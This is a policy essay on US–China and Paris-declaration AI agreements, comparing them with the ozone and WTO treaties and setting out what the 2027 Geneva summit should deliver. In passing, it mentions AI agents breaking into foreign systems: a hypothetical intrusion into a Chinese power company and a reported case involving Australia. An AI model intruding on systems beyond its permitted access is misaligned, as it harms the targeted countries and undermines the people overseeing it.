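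The meeting produced two statements of principle. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that President Trump told NBC he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't discussed what that meant. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved when militaries use AI to make decisions.

The military agreement goes further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing it in two ways. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". If a ship's defences automatically shot down an incoming missile because a sailor would take too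 long to decide, that would break the first version but probably not the second. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

Trump and Xi still disagreed about regulation. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think these curbs and an unfinished tariff deal could strain the relationship.

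An incident channel can be useful even between rivals, since they are the most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, a prompt message from Washington might prevent retaliation. Experience with other hotlines suggests that routine use matters as much as the equipment. When Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, operators exchanged test messages every hour. By contrast, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before they need to.

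Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could make progress there by naming the two offices that will send and answer alerts.

### What the Paris declaration adds

The declaration of 9 November comes closest so far to the arrangement in which countries share tests and keep their own limits. Its signatories want common ways of evaluating frontier models but leave safety standards to national authorities, so each government can still choose its own T. Unlike the WTO's food agreement, the declaration doesn't require a government to justify its choice with a risk assessment.

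Some of the agreement's less noticed promises deal with harm across borders. The governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including damage abroad. They also commit to secure channels for employees to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. According to the text at Government.nl, signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. If they do, a regulator in a signatory country such as Sierra Leone could compare models it cannot test itself.

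Companies could use the word "non-sensitive" to hide bad news. Suppose a company runs ten tests and its model fails two, both on cyberattacks. The company could reasonably withhold the details of how the attacks worked. But if it also withheld the failures, readers would see eight passes out of eight. A better rule would let the company keep the attack methods secret but require it to publish how many tests it ran and how many the model failed.

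Accounts of who signed differ. The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, names only six of those governments, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but adds a tenth company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Some may have signed after the first list went out, though that wouldn't explain why Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch list. Bessent took part in the discussion, but the United States didn't sign.

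The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Both points are fair. In the version that the French presidency published, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories write of "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results" but set no deadline for them. The missing deadline may matter more than the lack of penalties, because the Seoul commitments had no penalties either and their deadline still led several companies to act.

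### Do more members mean weaker duties?

A simple way to compare the seven agreements is to ask whether each names a specific action, sets a date for it, and lets outsiders check whether it happened.

The commitments that companies made in Seoul name an action, set a date and let outsiders check the result. The American and Chinese plan names an action and sets a date for talks, but outsiders can't see whether the channel works. The Paris declaration of 2026 names actions that outsiders could check but sets no date. Each of these three agreements had 20 or fewer participants. Among the four larger agreements, Bletchley led to a specific scientific report. The governments that signed in Paris in 2025 and in New Delhi accepted no duty that a critic could show they had failed to meet, and the UN dialogue in Geneva wasn't meant to produce duties.

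The pattern fits the claim that agreements with more members impose weaker duties. But there are only seven cases, and the small agreements differ from the large ones in other ways. Companies took on the duties in Seoul and many of those in the Paris declaration, and a company can change how it treats its own models without passing a law. The large agreements also cover many more subjects.

The United Kingdom's choices suggest that an agreement's subject matters as well as its size. It refused to sign the Paris text in February 2025, partly because it thought the text dealt too little with national security. In November 2026 it signed a text devoted to safety and security. A change of prime minister may have helped, but the later text was also closer to what the British government had said it wanted.

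The older agreements are exceptions to this pattern. The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties, and its members made the rules stricter as more countries joined. In 1987 they agreed to halve CFCs, and they later set a date for eliminating them and added dozens of other chemicals. The WTO has 166 members, and its food agreement is binding on all of them. In both cases, countries that stayed out missed trade benefits. A country outside the ozone treaty lost access to trade in CFCs and to the fund, and a country can't join the WTO for its lower tariffs without accepting the food rules.

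None of the seven AI agreements gives members much benefit or puts non-members at much of a disadvantage, so the easiest way to attract another signatory is to ask for less. The claim that wider membership means weaker duties is therefore true of AI diplomacy so far, but it probably reflects how governments have negotiated more than a general rule about large groups. Benefits reserved for members, such as faster product approval or computing time, might let the Paris group grow without weakening its duties.

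### How AI differs from beef and CFCs

Some of what made the older agreements work would be hard to reproduce for AI.

| | Hormones in beef | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders verify compliance? | Yes, by testing meat | Yes, by measuring the air | Only partly; use inside companies is hard to see |
| How many producers? | Many thousands of farms | A few dozen companies at most | A handful of leading developers |
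| Are there substitutes? | Beef from untreated cattle | Other chemicals | Models without the dangerous ability |
| How fast does the problem change? | Slowly | Slowly | Within months |

Verification is the largest difference. In 2018 the American scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced around half of the increase to eastern China without needing access to factories, because the gas had blown across the border and could be measured in air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

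A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is training a model to design proteins or serving millions of chatbot users. An AI agreement would have to rely more on access to companies, records of who buys chips, and employees who report wrongdoing. This makes the whistleblower channels in the Paris declaration more important than they seem.

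The small number of producers is more encouraging. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, so its decision in 1988 to stop making them changed the politics of the treaty. Frontier AI is at least as concentrated, and three of its leading American companies have signed the Paris declaration. This advantage fades as methods spread and other developers build on published weights. A rule that needs the cooperation of only six companies today might need that of 60 in a few years, unless it covers only the most capable models at any given time.

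Substitutes helped to end both older disputes. American ranchers could raise some cattle without hormones and sell that beef to Europe at a good price, so neither side had to give up its position. Chemical companies could sell other products to refrigerator makers. Nothing replaces a whole frontier AI model, so a government that asked a company to stop developing one would be asking it to give up its main product. Asking the company to remove a single dangerous ability is a much smaller request. Most customers want help with code, letters or spreadsheets, and wouldn't notice if the model couldn't explain how to make pathogens more infectious. Vaccine researchers would notice, so developers might need to offer them a separate version with tighter access controls. An agreement on particular abilities therefore has a better chance than one on AI development in general.

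The speed of AI development is harder to deal with. Europe had 15 months to comply with the hormone ruling. At the pace the UN's scientific panel found, the software tasks that AI agents can handle would grow at least fourfold in that time, so a ruling could easily concern a model its developer had already retired.

The ozone treaty offers a partial solution. Its members can tighten the limits on an already listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change then binds every member, including those that voted against it, without new ratification. An AI agreement could use the same method to update a test or threshold every six months and require ratification only for new duties. Governments would have to accept in advance some rules that they might later dislike, which the United States has shown no willingness to do. A softer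 version would let governments opt out publicly, as they can from the World Health Organization's regulations.

### What to look for in Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in the series in Geneva in June 2027. The UN's dialogue meets in New York the month before, and the United Kingdom wants to take international AI standards to the G20 that year, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Governments therefore have about six months, and at least three large meetings, to turn some of their promises into something others can check.

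By then, a successful incident channel would have a named office in Washington and another in Beijing, a published list of the events that trigger an alert, and a record of regular test messages. Without the tests, outsiders couldn't tell whether a lack of alerts by June meant that nothing serious had happened or that nobody was using the channel. If the two governments had sent 20 test messages and answered 19 within an hour, the first explanation would be more likely.

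The Paris signatories would have a public repository of results. A reasonable target would be for six of the nine companies to publish scores on the same test, including at least one score that a company would have preferred not to publish. The signatories would also have agreed how quickly to warn a foreign government when a model breaks into its systems. OpenAI took 12 weeks to tell Australia, so even a one-week limit would be a large improvement.

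A good text from the summit could be short. It might contain a duty to report serious incidents within a set time and a common test of whether AI models help people make biological weapons, with later deadlines and money for countries that need them. It would cover much of the danger only if the United States or China accepted it. If neither did, the leading American developers could promise to follow it, since several have already signed commitments that their government hasn't.

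A failed agreement might look more impressive than a successful one when it is signed. It could have 120 signatures and a long section on trustworthy AI, but no dates or funding, no telephone number for its incident channel, and only press releases in its repository. The clearest sign of failure would come afterwards, if an AI agent got into another country's systems and that country's government learned about it from the company three months later.
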